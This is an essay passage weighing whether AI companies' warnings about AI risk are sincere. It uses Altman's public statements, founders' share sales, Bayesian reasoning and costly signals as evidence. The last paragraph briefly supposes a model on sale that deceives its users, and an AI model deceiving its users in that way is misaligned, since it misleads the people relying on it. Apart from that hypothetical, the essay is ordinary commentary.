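AI companies' warnings may also be poor evidence of sincerity. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) points out that companies such as Anthropic regularly warn about the dangers of AI and then take in tens of billions of dollars. Investors can also read a warning that AI could soon build its own successors as a sign of how powerful the product might become. But warnings can also hurt a company by frightening customers and encouraging regulation.

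Sam Altman's record shows how hard it is to separate sincerity from self-interest. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He has since called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", in a blog post that still contained some of his earlier language about existential risk, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. A commenter on *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech conspiracy?* thinks his actions are "entirely consistent" with exaggerating the danger to win support for OpenAI and playing it down later.

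They are, but they are also consistent with a sincere person who became more optimistic or thought the debate had grown too heated. Under Bayes' rule, an explanation gains support only if it makes the behavior more likely than the alternatives do. The timing helps a little, because Altman wrote the 2015 warning some months before he and others announced OpenAI, when he had less to gain from it. The warning is therefore better evidence of what he believed than anything he has said since as OpenAI's chief executive.

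Share sales are just as easy to misread. The Anthropic co-founders sold a tiny fraction of their stakes at the public offering, and founders would do that whether or not they expected AGI. A much larger sale might not show doubt either, because under Merton's formula a cautious investor should diversify even with a very optimistic forecast.

Statements and decisions that hurt the person making them are better evidence of sincerity. An executive who says that AI might one day be dangerous loses little, but one who tells customers that the model now on sale deceives its users, or delays a profitable release because of a flaw outsiders hadn't noticed, gives up money that an insincere executive would want to keep.
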